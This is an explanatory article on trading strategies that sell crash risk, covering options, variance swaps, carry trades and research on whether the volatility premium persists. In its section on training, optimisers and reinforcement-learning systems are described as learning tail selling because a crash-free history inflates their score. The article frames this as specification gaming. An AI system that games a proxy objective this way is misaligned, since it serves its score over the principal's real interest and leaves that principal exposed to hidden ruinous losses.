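# Trading Strategies That Learn to Sell Crash Risk: Fair Premium or Gamed Objective?

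## What it means to sell crash risk, and how a trained system comes to do it

Selling crash risk means taking regular income in return for covering a large loss if one comes. An earthquake insurer, for example, collects premiums every year and once in a long while pays out many years of premiums at once. Traders sell crash risk through options, swaps on market volatility and some currency positions. Tail risk is the risk of a rare loss that is large compared with ordinary gains and losses (the "tail" is the far end of the range of possible returns). Tail selling means taking on that risk for income.

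A computer program can learn to sell crash risk without being instructed to. A learned strategy is a trading rule that an optimiser finds by trying many rules and keeping whichever scores best. When the score is past return, selling crash risk often scores very well. Some argue that such a system earns a risk premium, the expected return above the risk-free rate that an investor receives for bearing a risk. Others argue that the score left out losses that had yet to happen, and that this omission explains nearly all of the system's success.

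### How the positions pay

An option is a contract that gives its holder the right to trade an asset at a fixed price (the strike) on or before a fixed date. A call is a right to buy, and a put is a right to sell. A put gains value as the asset's price falls below the strike, so it works as insurance for anyone who owns the asset. The put's seller, or "writer", collects its price upfront and owes any later payout.

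The economist James Hamilton gave an example on the blog Econbrowser. With the S&P 500 index of large American companies near 1250, a put with a strike of 1150, expiring in March 2006, cost about $750 and paid $100 for every point by which the index finished below 1150. If the index finished above the strike, the seller kept the $750 and owed nothing. If it finished at 1050, a fall of 16%, the seller owed $10,000, more than thirteen times the premium.

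A variance swap has a similar payoff but no strike price for the asset. Two parties agree on a level of variance, the square of volatility, which is the usual measure of how much prices move. At the end, the seller, who is "short" variance, receives the agreed level minus the actual variance, times a fixed sum. Suppose they agree on 400, or volatility of 20% a year. A calm month with volatility of 15% produces a variance of 225 and a gain of 175. A crash month with volatility of 80% produces a variance of 6,400 and a loss of 6,000, about 34 calm months' income. Sellers hope to earn the variance risk premium, which is the gap between the variance implied by option prices and the variance sellers expect.

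Carry is the income a position earns if prices do not move. *Carry* (Koijen, Moskowitz and colleagues, 2018) splits any asset's return into its carry, the expected change in its price and an unexpected shock. In the best-known case, a trader borrows in a currency with a low interest rate and lends in one with a high rate. On 8 November 2007, a trader could borrow Japanese yen at 0.87% and invest in Australian dollars at 7.09%, according to slides for *Carry Trades and Currency Crashes* (Brunnermeier, Nagel and Pedersen, 2008). The carry was 6.22 percentage points a year, or about half a point a month, and the trader kept it as long as the yen did not rise much against the Australian dollar.

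Textbook theory predicts that the high-interest currency will fall by enough to cancel the interest gap. Using data for 1986 to 2006, *Carry Trades and Currency Crashes* (2009) found that on average this did not happen, but that high-interest currencies did tend to fall abruptly. Skewness, a statistic that is negative when the extreme moves are mostly downward, averaged −0.32 for the Australian dollar against the US dollar and +0.32 for the yen. Traders say that exchange rates go "up by the stairs and down by the elevator". Brunnermeier and colleagues suggest that losses set off a chain of further losses, while gains have no comparable effect, because traders who lose money run into their borrowing limits and have to sell, which pushes the price down further.

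Carry strategies count as tail selling only when they are prone to crashes, and not all of them are. Koijen and colleagues found positive skewness in several carry strategies outside currencies, and almost no skewness in a portfolio that combined every asset class.

### A worked example

Measured as return above the risk-free rate, a strategy that gains 1 unit in 99 months out of 100 and loses L units in the other averages 0.99 − 0.01 × L per month. It beats the risk-free rate on average only if L is less than 99.

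| Loss L | Mean per month | Break-even chance of loss | Average loss in worst 5% of months | Mean in a record with no loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | +0.39 | 1.64% | 11.2 | +1 |
| 99 | 0 | 1.00% | 19.0 | +1 |
| 150 | −0.51 | 0.66% | 29.2 | +1 |

The chance that a three-year record contains no loss is 0.99 to the power 36, or about 70%. In all of those records, the good, neutral and bad bargains show the same thirty-six gains of 1.

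The standard performance measures do not help much. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. Over the long run, the annual Sharpe ratios here are about 0.22, zero and −0.12. In a record with no loss, the standard deviation is zero, so the ratio has no upper limit. With a little everyday noise added, the ratio is finite but still very large. Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss that a position will not exceed with a stated probability, often 95%. Since the loss comes in only 1 month in 100, the 95% VaR is the same whether L is 60 or 150. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss in the cases at or beyond the VaR, does differ between them, as the table's fourth column shows for the worst 5% of months. But that column is calculated from the true odds, and estimating CVaR from a record without a loss gives the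 same harmless-looking figure for each.

The third column of the table helps explain what a premium is. The real-world probability of an event is how often it happens, here 1%. The risk-neutral probability is the one implied by market prices, at which the contract would break even. With L = 60, that probability is 1 in 61, or 1.64%. The price overstates how often the loss happens, as it does when investors pay to avoid bad outcomes, and the seller earns the difference. With L = 150, the implied probability is below the real one, so the seller charges too little to cover the expected loss.

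Using data to tell these apart takes a very long time. Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, calculated how many years an investor would need to estimate the yearly probability p of a rare event with a standard error of one percentage point. The answer is p(1 − p)/0.01², which is 475 years for an event with a true probability of 5% a year.

### How training arrives at the position

An optimiser needs a number to maximise. The principal, meaning the firm, client or asset owner the strategy is meant to serve, usually wants something like wealth that grows and survives a bad year. Designers can't measure this directly from past prices, so they choose a proxy objective, a score they can measure, such as total profit on past data or the Sharpe ratio.

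The optimiser then generates candidate rules. In reinforcement learning, a common method, the program takes trading actions in a replay or simulation of a market, receives a numerical reward after each, and adjusts its rule to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Suppose one candidate has a real forecasting edge and earns 0.5 a month with a standard deviation of 2. Another is the tail-selling rule with L = 150. Over three years without a crash, the forecasting rule will typically show an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.9. The tail seller earns twice as much with almost no variation, so the optimiser keeps it. The loss of 150 had no effect on this choice because the adjustments came only from rewards in the data, where that loss never occurred. If the score is total profit, the program will also increase the position to the designers' limit, since doubling it would have doubled the income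 in every month of the history.

A longer history makes a tail-selling rule more likely to show a crash, but searching over more rules offsets some of that benefit. Over twenty years, a given tail-selling rule has about a 9% chance of showing no crash. Among 1,000 such rules whose crashes are independent, about 90 will show none, and those will rank highest. Lo calculated the same effect for fund managers and found that the best of 30 funds with no skill will show, on average, a Sharpe ratio of about 2. In real markets, crashes often hit many positions together. When they do, a history exposes either most of the tail sellers or none of them, depending on whether it includes a crash.

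Selling crash risk can look good even over a period that includes market turmoil. Lo constructed a hypothetical fund, Capital Decimation Partners, that only sold S&P 500 puts with strikes about 7% below the index, using actual prices from 1992 to 1999. It had a Sharpe ratio of 1.94, against 0.98 for the index, and lost money in 6 months out of 96, against 36 for the index. In the turmoil after Russia's 1998 default, the fund lost 18.3% in August and 16.2% in September, but it still finished the year up 87.3%. An optimiser choosing between the two on Sharpe ratio would have picked the fund.

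Banning options would not prevent a system from selling crash risk. Lo also described a fund that held only shares and cash. It bought more of a stock as the price fell and sold as the price rose, in proportions that reproduce the payoff of a written put. When the stock dropped from $40.25 to $36.50 in one week, the fund's holding rose from 5,850 shares to 33,013. Someone reading the trades would see an ordinary bet that prices will recover. A program that can trade only shares could arrive at a similar rule without its designers mentioning puts or its list of positions showing any.

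Simulated training markets can also omit crashes. Chen (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker*, notes that most reinforcement-learning systems for hedging options learn in model-generated markets that do not capture the crashes in real data. Chen trained one on historical data instead and tested it on 2018 to 2023. Its CVaR was 3.1% lower than that of delta hedging, the traditional method of offsetting an option's exposure by trading the underlying asset. It also beat the same system trained in simulated markets. The gain is small and comes from a single test path. The system's job was to limit tail losses, so it is not an example of tail selling, but the result suggests that the crashes in the training data affect which tail position a system learns.

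Training can also wrongly reject a strategy. About 30% of three-year histories in the worked example contain at least one loss. With exactly one, the L = 60 strategy averages −0.69 a month, so the optimiser rejects it even though it makes money in the long run. A rejected strategy never trades, so only wrongly accepting one puts real money at risk.

### What the two sides claim

Buyers of crash protection may have good reason to pay a premium for it. A pension fund that holds shares is poorest just after a crash, so it may sensibly pay more for a put than the put returns on average, much as a homeowner does for fire insurance. The seller takes on that risk and wants a profit for doing so. Santa-Clara and Saretto, in *Option Strategies*, found returns to option sellers so high that crash risk could justify them only if crashes were implausibly more likely than they have been historically.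 On this view, an optimiser that learns to sell puts has found a real source of income, and long quiet periods are normal when selling insurance. Even Lo, whose article warns about disguised put selling, accepts that the risk suits some investors. Catastrophe reinsurers, which insure other insurers, make a business of selling this kind of protection, and they understand the loss profile and hold reserves to match.

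Critics can accept all of that, because their objection is to the score. A history without a crash gives L = 60 and L = 150 the same score, so a high score is no evidence that the optimiser picked the well-paid risk, and if it did, that was luck. Critics therefore see this as specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that fails the purpose behind it. People did this before optimisers did. Lo describes writing puts with strike prices far below the market price as a well-known trick of unscrupulous hedge-fund managers who want an impressive record quickly.

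A positive mean does not protect the seller from ruin, either. Hamilton's Econbrowser post argues that a market fall will eventually wipe out a fund that keeps rolling its gains into bigger put sales. His objection is more to the size of the position than to its price. With L = 60, one loss takes a tenth of the capital of a seller who has 600 but bankrupts a seller who has 50, even though the mean is +0.39 for both. Margin calls, which are demands for more collateral as a position loses value, can force a seller out sooner, and Santa-Clara and Saretto found that they do so precisely when the trade is losing.

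Much of the disagreement comes from treating three separate questions as one. The first is whether a premium exists, which depends on prices. In the example, there is a premium if L is below 99. The second is whether the principal wants the exposure. A reinsurer with large reserves may be glad to accept L = 60, while a charity that must pay its staff in the month after a crash can reasonably refuse it. The third is who bears the loss. If L = 99, the mean is zero and there is no premium, but a manager who keeps a fifth of each month's gain and shares none of the losses still collects 19.8 units per hundred months on average, and the clients lose the same amount.

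## The argument that sellers of crash protection earn a fair premium

The case for letting a system sell crash risk on behalf of a particular firm or fund has four premises.

1. Some investors want to get rid of crash risk.
2. Every contract that protects them needs a seller, so someone must hold the risk.
3. The price of protection exceeds the expected loss, because the loss arrives when money is worth most.
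4. This principal can bear the loss more cheaply than the buyer can.

Most of the research concerns the first three claims, which are about markets. The fourth is about one principal's finances, so market data alone cannot establish it.

### Who wants to be rid of crash risk

Many people and firms carry risks they cannot sell, such as the chance of losing a job or a major customer in a recession. Economists call this background risk. *Who Buys Options from Whom* (Huang, 2002) cites a result by Franke, Stapleton and Subrahmanyam that, among investors with the same type of risk preferences, those with background risk tend to buy options and those without it tend to sell them. So options can trade even if nobody is mistaken about the odds.

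Huang concludes that differing tastes and beliefs cannot by themselves explain the demand for portfolio insurance, which puts a floor under the value of a whole portfolio. The economist Hayne Leland had argued in 1980 that differences in taste determine who buys it. Huang re-examined this argument in a model where investors can trade any claim on the market. Each investor's ideal position was a bundle of call options, bought or sold, sometimes with a share of the market added, and that bundle had no floor. Background risk gives the first premise better support.

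### Whether someone must hold it

Options move crash risk between people without changing the total. Every put has a writer, but the number of puts is not fixed. If nobody will write one at a price a shareholder will pay, the shareholder keeps the risk.

According to *Dynamical Diagnosis and Solutions for Resilient Natural and Social Systems* (2012), investors wanted more puts than banks and others were able or willing to sell. Leland and Mark Rubinstein therefore devised portfolio insurance, a trading rule that creates a synthetic put by selling shares as their price falls. Whoever bought those shares took on the role of the put's seller without collecting a premium. When many investors followed the rule at once, their selling pushed prices down and set off more selling.

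Sellers need a reason to offer crash protection. In the standard theory of Black and Scholes, a dealer can completely hedge an option it has sold by continuously trading the underlying asset. Heavy demand then has no effect on the option's price, because selling another one adds no risk. *Demand-Based Option Pricing* (Garleanu, Pedersen and Poteshman, 2009) models dealers who cannot hedge perfectly.

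Suppose an index stands at 100, and a dealer sells a put with a strike of 93 and hedges by shorting 0.15 units of the index, a position that gains when the index falls. If the index falls slowly, the dealer can add to the hedge along the way. If it opens one morning at 80, the hedge has gained 3 and the put is worth about 13, leaving a loss of about 10 before counting the premium. The dealer wants to be paid for bearing that risk.

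In the model of Garleanu and colleagues, buying pressure raises an option's price in proportion to the variance of the part of its price changes that dealers cannot hedge. If the typical size of that unhedged risk doubles, the same demand has four times the effect on the price. Demand for one option also raises the prices of others, in proportion to how closely their unhedgeable parts move together. Dealers who have sold puts with neighbouring strikes lose money on both in the same overnight drop, so heavy buying of one raises the price of the other. Using data that separate dealers' positions from customers', they found that demand pressure helps explain several long-standing puzzles in option prices.

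The second premise therefore claims only that someone will hold the risk if the price is high enough. That price depends partly on how much risk dealers already hold. When a learned strategy starts selling puts, it adds to the supply of protection. If many firms train similar systems on the same price history, they may compete away the premium seen in that history.

### Why the price can exceed the expected loss

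The third premise has a precise form. Let M be marginal utility, the value to an investor of one more dollar in given circumstances. It is high when the investor is poor and low when the investor is rich. Dew-Becker and Giglio (2025), in *The Decline of the Variance Risk Premium*, start from the standard condition that a dollar invested at gross return R satisfies E(M × R) = 1, where E means the average over all outcomes. If it were worth more than a dollar, investors would buy more until it was not. The risk-free asset satisfies the same condition. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that M times the excess return must average zero. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how two quantities move together. Rearranging gives

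expected excess return = −Cov(M, R) / E(M).

An asset that loses money when M is high has a negative covariance with M, so investors will hold it only if it pays more than the risk-free rate on average.

The earlier strategy with L = 60 crashes in 1% of months. If M is 1 in a calm month and 1.65 in a crash, its average is 1.0065. With two states, the covariance is the product of the two probabilities and the two differences: 0.99 × 0.01 × (1.65 − 1) × (−60 − 1), or about −0.393. Dividing by 1.0065 and changing the sign gives 0.39, exactly the strategy's average monthly gain. An investor who values a dollar in a crash as much as 1.65 dollars in a calm month would therefore be indifferent to adding a little more of the trade.

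Now suppose the same loss, with the same odds, comes at times unrelated to anyone's fortunes. M is then 1 in both states, the covariance is zero, and the relation gives no premium. The seller would only break even, as with L = 99. In this theory, a loss earns the seller a premium only if it comes in bad times, however large or rare it is.

But the relation does not show why M is high. Dew-Becker and Giglio note that M can reflect errors in investors' beliefs as well as investors' preferences. The figure of 1.65 is equally consistent with buyers who correctly put the chance of a crash at 1% but badly need money when one comes, and with buyers who value every dollar the same but wrongly believe the chance is 1.64%.

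### Rival explanations of the premium

Economists have offered three main explanations for why index puts have historically been expensive. Ordinary investors may dislike crashes so much that they pay extra for protection, dealers may have limited capacity and charge for the risk they absorb, or buyers may simply overpay.

Dew-Becker and Giglio found a way to compare the first two. If ordinary shareholders strongly dislike crashes, that should affect share returns as well as option prices. They therefore calculated returns back to 1926 on synthetic puts, which use only trades in the stock market. These had a correlation above 90% with traded puts and paid off in every crash of the period.

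They measured both kinds of put against the capital asset pricing model (CAPM), which sets an asset's required return by how strongly it moves with the market. An asset's alpha is its return above that requirement. Over the full history, traded puts had strongly negative alphas for their buyers, but synthetic puts had alphas indistinguishable from zero. This suggests that the extra cost came from the options market rather than from shareholders' fear of crashes. They attribute it to the difficulty ordinary investors had in selling options, which left the most eager buyers to set the price. The alphas of traded puts have risen to about zero since roughly 2010, as trading became easier.

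The test is limited because reading shareholders' preferences from synthetic puts requires assumptions that Dew-Becker and Giglio themselves call relatively strong, and because trading costs would have prevented anyone from running the strategy for most of the century. But option prices raise another difficulty for pure risk aversion, since they often imply that investors like risk in some states of the market, which standard theory does not readily explain.

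Some evidence also suggests that buyers overpay. Ilmanen (2012), in *Do Financial Markets Reward Buying or Selling Insurance and Lottery Tickets*, found that sellers of both financial insurance and lottery-like investments have earned positive returns over the long run. Lottery-like investments do not protect their owners from hard times, so the need for money in a crash cannot explain why people overpay for them. A taste for rare, large payoffs could explain why people overpay for both. *On the Demand for Portfolio Insurance* reports that individual investors drive the demand for such insurance and buy it at high cost from institutions. They want relatively more of it when the VIX, an index of the volatility implied by option prices, is low, which is when protection is cheap in dollars but expensive in relative terms.

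The evidence suggests that the premium on index puts comes mainly from limits on how much risk dealers can take, though buyers may also overpay by mistake. The cause affects whether the premium is fair. A dealer who charges for scarce capacity to bear risk provides a service, and a newcomer with spare capacity can earn the same fee until competitors arrive. A seller who profits from buyers' mistakes may earn just as much, but the insurance argument does not justify that profit.

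### Whether the premium is enough for this principal

In *The Cost of Capital for Alternative Investments*, Jurek and Stafford (2015) found that, by conventional measures, hedge funds earned 6% to 10% a year more before fees than their risk required from 1996 to 2012. Yet Jurek and Stafford could not reliably distinguish the funds' returns from those of a mechanical rule that sold put options on the S&P 500.

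Jurek and Stafford's 2013 working paper, which covers 1996 to 2010, describes a strategy that sold an index put at the end of each month, kept its collateral in cash, and bought the put back a month later. On 31 January 1996, with the index at 636, it sold a put with a strike of 610 for $2.375. Covering the worst possible loss in full would have required about $604, but the strategy used leverage of two, so it put up half that amount. It bought the put back in February for $1.875. The 50-cent profit and $1.32 of interest amounted to a return of 0.6%. Lo's Capital Decimation Partners used about three and a half times as much leverage.

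Jurek and Stafford chose the leverage to match the hedge funds' average return, so matching that average is not evidence. The rule also matched the funds' large losses in 1998 and 2008 and their flat results after the internet bubble burst, and these matches are the useful evidence. The rule did less well in calm years, and the standard linear models, which assume that a fund's return moves in proportion to a few market factors, explained more of the quarter-to-quarter variation.

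The put-writing rules did better than the linear models on new data. Jurek and Stafford fitted both to returns up to June 2003 and tested them on the next seven and a half years. For all twelve equity-related hedge fund indices, a joint test of average returns and the shape of the errors rejected the linear models but not put writing. Put writing was a poor match for funds trading mainly in currencies, commodities or credit. The results are good evidence that equity-related funds as a group carried a risk much like that of written puts, though individual managers may have done something quite different.

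Jurek and Stafford then calculated the return an investor should have required for this risk. Their investor would normally hold 60% shares and 40% cash, but puts 35% or 50% of the portfolio into alternative investments such as hedge funds. Ivy League endowments similarly had 40% of their combined assets in non-traditional investments in 2010, while such investments made up only about 2% of global wealth. Jurek and Stafford attribute the gap to the cost of learning about these investments, which makes a small holding hardly worthwhile.

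The hedge fund index earned 6.3% a year above the risk-free rate after fees. The table compares this with the required return, also measured above the risk-free rate.

| Basis for the required return | Required, % a year | Earned minus required |
|---|---|---|
| CAPM | 3.0 | +3.3 |
| Put-like losses, tiny holding | 4.1 | +2.2 |
| Put-like losses, 35% holding | 6.9 | −0.6 |
| Put-like losses, 50% holding | 8.7 | −2.5 |

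The last row does not subtract exactly because of rounding. By the CAPM's estimate, the endowments earned more than twice the return they needed. Once Jurek and Stafford accounted for the shape of the losses and the size of the holding, the surplus disappeared. Neither shortfall is statistically distinguishable from zero, so a cautious reading is that these investors roughly broke even after allowing for risk.

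The size of the holding matters because it changes how much an extra dollar is worth to the investor after a crash. Jurek and Stafford explain in a 2011 draft that, in traditional analysis, the required return rises linearly as an investor holds more of a risky asset, but with crash risk it rises at an increasing rate. In their model, an investor's marginal utility is proportional to wealth raised to the power −3.3. A crash that takes 10% of the investor's wealth makes the next dollar worth 1.4 times as much as before. The multiple is 3.2 for a 30% loss and nearly 10 for a 50% loss.

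For the seller who gains 1 or loses 60, the trade compensates the investor as long as a dollar in a crash is worth no more than 1.65 dollars in calm times, a value it reaches when the investor loses about 14% of total wealth. Beyond that point, selling more still raises the average return but no longer compensates for the added risk. The 14% includes losses on everything else the investor owns. Someone with 60% of their wealth in shares loses 12% of their total wealth if shares fall by a fifth, which leaves only about 2% for losses on puts.

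An investor can earn a premium for selling crash protection and still be paid too little for the risk. How much is enough depends on the investor's other assets and on how much crash risk they already hold.

Before fees, the put-writing rule earned about 4 percentage points a year more than the hedge fund index did after fees. An endowment with 35% in the rule would have beaten its required return by 3.3 points, although that estimate is statistically borderline. The premium may therefore have been large enough to compensate for the crash risk, and most of the surplus may have gone to managers' fees.

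Several other features of the study probably make the investors' results look too good. Hedge fund indices tend to leave out failed funds, and investors who arrived late probably earned over 3 percentage points a year less than the index. The required returns also assume crashes about as severe as past ones, and would be noticeably higher if the tail were slightly worse. But an investor less averse to losses than the one in the model would need a smaller premium.

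The study also shows how relying on a standard risk measure can lead to the wrong trade. Jurek and Stafford compared four put-writing rules with about the same average return. As the strikes moved further below the index and leverage rose, the rules' beta, the CAPM's measure of market risk, fell from 0.53 to 0.22. The required return under the CAPM would therefore be lower for the rules whose losses came in the worst markets. An optimiser that maximises return with a penalty for beta would move towards those rules.

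### Who is a natural seller

A natural seller of crash protection is someone whom a crash hurts less than it hurts the buyer. Suppose a crash happens in one month out of 100, and a dollar received in a crash is worth $3 in calm times to the buyer but only $1.20 to the seller. For a premium of $1 in each calm month, the buyer will accept a crash payout of $33 or more, and the seller will offer up to $82.50. Any payout between those figures makes both better off. If the seller also valued a crash dollar at $3, there would be no gain to share.

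A seller with a long horizon can wait for later premiums to make up for a loss. The seller must also be able to avoid selling assets at the bottom, which requires spare cash and no debts that lenders can call in. Many hedge funds do not meet these conditions. Jurek and Stafford point out that they depend on borrowing and outside investors, both of which become more expensive or disappear after losses. A university endowment looks better placed because it may expect to last for centuries, but it has background risk of its own if donors give less in a recession while students need more aid. Jurek and Stafford doubt the popular "endowment model", which holds that long-term institutions have an advantage in earning extra returns from illiquid investments.

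Every crash-protection contract needs a seller, as supporters of tail selling sometimes point out, but that doesn't show that a particular principal must be the one to sell it. Cochrane's *Portfolios for Long-Term Investors* (2021) recommends thinking about the whole market and how investors differ within it. Advisor Perspectives' *Style Boxes Are Meaningless* (2021) summarises the central point that the average investor must hold the market portfolio, and anyone who departs from it needs someone else to depart in the opposite direction. Good reasons to differ include a longer horizon, less need for cash or fewer uninsurable risks. NBER's *New Facts in Finance, and Portfolio Advice for a Multifactor World*, a digest of Cochrane's earlier work, concludes that no single piece of portfolio advice can suit everyone.

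A learned strategy trained only on market prices has no information about how well the firm using it can withstand losses. Two firms could give the same optimiser the same data and receive the same put-selling rule, even if one has ample cash and the other would have to sell assets in the first bad week. Both would earn the same premium, but it might be enough to justify the risk only for the first firm.

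## How large the premium is, and whether it still exists

Both firms would also be relying on the premium staying as large as it was in their training data. Sellers of index options earned a large premium until about 2010. The best evidence suggests that sellers of S&P 500 options have since earned little beyond the ordinary reward for exposure to the stock market.

### The older record

The simplest measure of the premium compares the volatility implied by option prices with the volatility that follows. From 1990 to 2018 the VIX averaged 19.3% and realised volatility 15.1%, according to *Long Volatility Premium*. In *Volatility Risk Endures*, Swedroe reports a gap of about four percentage points in each of the periods 1996–99, 2000–09 and 2010–12, and says implied volatility exceeded realised volatility 85% of the time between January 1990 and September 2014.

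The 85% says little about profit, since a seller can win in almost every month and still lose money on average.

Actual payoffs are more informative. LeCompte's *Huge Premium for Equity Market Variance Swaps?* summarises work by Oleg Bondarenko on S&P 500 variance swaps from January 1990 to December 2009. Buyers lost an average of 26.3% a month. Sellers occasionally took large losses, but their Sharpe ratio was 0.42, compared with 0.08 for the index. The period includes the 2008 crisis but not the October 1987 crash.

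*Long Volatility Premium* also compares two indices published by Cboe, the Chicago options exchange. One tracks a strategy that sells S&P 500 puts and keeps cash as collateral. It rose 1,835% from 1986 to 2018, or about 9.5% a year. The other, which tracks a strategy that holds the shares and buys puts 5% below the market, rose 708%, or about 6.6% a year.

But put sellers gain when shares rise, and shares rose a great deal in those decades. To isolate what sellers earned for bearing crash risk, researchers look at alpha, the return beyond what the CAPM requires.

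### A century of synthetic puts

Dew-Becker and Giglio build each synthetic put from an imaginary contract, such as one expiring in a month with a strike 5% below the market. Each day they calculate the contract's delta, the amount its value would change if the index rose by one point. They take a position of that size in the market for a day, then recalculate. A put's delta is negative, so the position is always short, and it grows as the market falls. The volatility forecast in the calculation uses only data available at the time.

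Suppose the index is at 100 and the delta is −0.15. The index falls to 97, so the short position earns 0.45, and the delta moves to −0.35. If the index then falls to 90, the larger position earns another 2.45. If it instead climbs back to 100, the position loses 1.05, for a net loss of 0.60. Losses from such reversals are the cost of holding a synthetic put. Its average return therefore depends on how share prices move from day to day, and option dealers have no influence on it.

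Dew-Becker and Giglio point out that this makes a synthetic put a bet on momentum, the tendency of market moves to continue in the same direction. It would earn a negative alpha only if the market tended to bounce back after falls. The alphas were much the same when they assumed volatility of 15% on every day since 1926, so the result hardly depends on the volatility forecast.

The results are information ratios, which are Sharpe ratios for the part of a return that is unrelated to the market. A negative ratio means the buyer did badly and the seller did well. For synthetic puts from 1926 to 2022, the 95% confidence intervals exclude anything below −0.2 at every strike. For traded puts from 1987 to 2005, the ratio was as low as −0.75. This is larger in size than the stock market's Sharpe ratio, so selling puts in those years earned more for its risk than owning shares did.

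The premium later faded. Dew-Becker and Giglio split the sample at May 2012, a date they chose because dealers' positions changed then, rather than to maximize the contrast in returns. The information ratio of traded puts rose from −0.6 before that date to 0.09 afterwards. This change is statistically significant, but the change for synthetic puts is not.

Most or all of the convergence came before the Covid crash of March 2020, which produced a large gain for put buyers and could by itself distort a ten-year average. By January 2020, the gap between traded and synthetic puts over the previous ten years was no longer significant.

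The ten and a half years after May 2012 are still a short sample. The standard error of an annual information ratio is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of years, or about 0.3 here, so the data are consistent with any true ratio from roughly −0.5 to 0.7. They show that the premium fell, but a modest one may remain.

A June 2026 version of the study, with data through 2025, still places the break around 2012 using several tests, according to Harbourfront Technologies' *Is the VRP Still the Same Risk Premium?* (2026). That version covers puts, variance swaps and straddles, which combine a put and a call at the same strike. Dew-Becker and Giglio's review *Recent Developments in Financial Risk and the Real Economy* (2023) cites similar results from David Bates, who used different methods, and from Steven Heston and Viktor Todorov, who found zero alpha for S&P 500 variance since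 2006.

### What is left of it

Sellers can still earn a premium when their alpha is zero. Volatility rises when the market falls, so volatility sellers lose money when shareholders do, and they earn a premium for taking that risk. Dew-Becker and Giglio claim that this premium is now no larger than the CAPM would predict, so an investor could get the same reward per unit of market risk by buying an index fund.

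A variance premium can exist and still contain no alpha, which helps to reconcile Dew-Becker and Giglio's results with research that still finds a premium. *Systematic Variance Risk Everywhere in Equity Option Markets* (Dickerson, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) reports that variance buyers pay a premium in options on indices, single stocks and exchange-traded funds (ETFs). *The term structure of the price of variance risk* finds a premium at horizons of up to nine months and reports that it rises in times of stress. Dew-Becker and Giglio's result also concerns S&P 500 options, and the premium on other assets may have changed differently.

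*Model Doubt, Risk Aversion, and the Threshold for Trading* (Aboussalah, 2026) estimates that the "entropy premium", roughly half the gap between implied and realised variance, has averaged 1.02% a year since 1990, with a 95% interval from 0.81% to 1.27%. This 36-year average includes both the high-premium period and the low-premium one, so it cannot show whether the premium has declined.

### Why it may have shrunk

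If dealers charge a premium for risk they cannot hedge, that premium should fall when they carry less of the risk or can hedge it more cheaply. Dew-Becker and Giglio looked for evidence of both changes.

They measured dealers' risk by gamma, the rate at which an option's delta changes as the index moves. A dealer that has sold more options than it has bought is usually short gamma. To stay hedged, it must sell the index after falls and buy after rises, and it loses money on large moves in either direction. Cboe's trading records for 1996 to 2022 show that dealers were consistently short gamma in S&P 500 options until around the 2008 financial crisis. Their net gamma then rose to zero or slightly above. In a regression, put buyers' returns relative to the synthetic puts were worse when dealers had recently been more short gamma, as the explanation predicts.

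Hedging also became cheaper and more reliable as trading costs and basis risk fell. Basis risk is the risk that the futures a dealer hedges with will not track the index. Dew-Becker and Giglio (2023), in *Risk Preferences Implied by Synthetic Options*, note that S&P 500 futures at times traded 20% below the index during the 1987 crash. A dealer who had sold puts had to sell futures at that discount to stay hedged. In the autumn of 2008, the gap never exceeded about 5%.

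The premium's disappearance coincided more closely with the shift in dealers' positions than with the change in basis risk, which had settled at about its present level by the early 2000s, roughly a decade earlier. Dew-Becker and Giglio suggest that dealers may have needed the 2008 crisis to learn that hedging in a crash had become safer. That's plausible, but much else changed in finance after 2008, and one shift in positions alongside one shift in prices can't establish the cause.

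The risk itself does not seem to have shrunk. Dew-Becker and Giglio found no clear downward trend in market jumps or in the errors left after daily hedging, and the skewness of S&P 500 returns became more negative. Sellers now earn less for bearing this risk, perhaps because more of them are willing to bear it. The 2023 review cites the growth of hedge funds and of exchange-traded products that sell volatility.

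### Disagreement among traders

Professional option traders are split as well. *The options experts who think vol selling is a broken trade*, a Risk.net article, reports that some believe the premium has vanished while others believe it comes and goes. Benn Eifert of QVR Advisors, a volatility hedge fund, mocked the trade by posting a video captioned "Selling options for passive income," in which a man inside an inflatable ball on water falls over every time he tries to stand up.

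The investment firm Capstone, in *The curious case of the missing volatility risk premium*, says that the average short-term premium in S&P 500 volatility has been zero since the Covid crash. Dew-Becker and Giglio place the break several years earlier, but the two sources may be measuring different things, since a raw gap between implied and realised volatility can persist after the alpha has disappeared. Capstone also argues that investors must now "work harder and smarter", but it has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it offers to do this work for them.

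According to an article from CAIA, an association for investment professionals, the premium rises and falls. Option-selling indices used to offer similar returns to shares, with less volatility, it argues, but now offer "equity-like risk with lower returns". Moontower Meta's *A devilish question for option sellers* accepts that options are overpriced on average, though the trader who wrote it spent two decades owning them more often than selling them.

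Despite these doubts, assets in ETFs that sell equity volatility grew from $15 billion in early 2022 to more than $80 billion, according to Premialab's *The Options Experts who Think Vol Selling is a Broken Trade*. Banks run another 460 or so programmes of this kind, which may hold as much as $92 billion. Most of the ETF money arrived long after 2012, so it cannot have caused the original decline in the premium, though it could help keep the premium low.

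### Ilmanen and Taleb

In a 2012 survey of evidence from many markets, Ilmanen found that selling insurance earned positive long-run returns. He treated carry as closely related to selling volatility. *Risk Premia* (2014) offers similar evidence from a strategy that sold variance swaps on American and German share indices, crude oil, gold and two currency pairs from 1996 to 2014. The paper found that the premium was tied mainly to negative skewness and less to volatility.

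The former option trader Nassim Taleb replied that no such collection of studies could settle the matter. In a letter to the *Financial Analysts Journal* (Taleb 2013, *Letters to the Editor*), he objected that Ilmanen had left out the 1987 crash. The omission is serious because options with strikes far from the market price pay so much in a crash. Taleb calculated that if the market moves 12 standard deviations, an option with a strike that far away returns 5,000 times the value it loses on an ordinary day, or about twenty years of income for the seller. At 20 standard deviations the multiple is 230,000, or about nine centuries of trading days. He concluded that one would need more than 2,000 years of data without a crash like that of 1987 to call selling such options safe.

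An option seller can also fail without the market reaching the strike. If implied volatility quadruples, an option struck at the current market price becomes four times as expensive, but one struck 15 standard deviations away becomes about 3,300 times as expensive. Taleb gives the example of Victor Niederhoffer, a speculator whose fund went bust when implied volatility jumped, even though the options that ruined it expired worthless a few weeks later.

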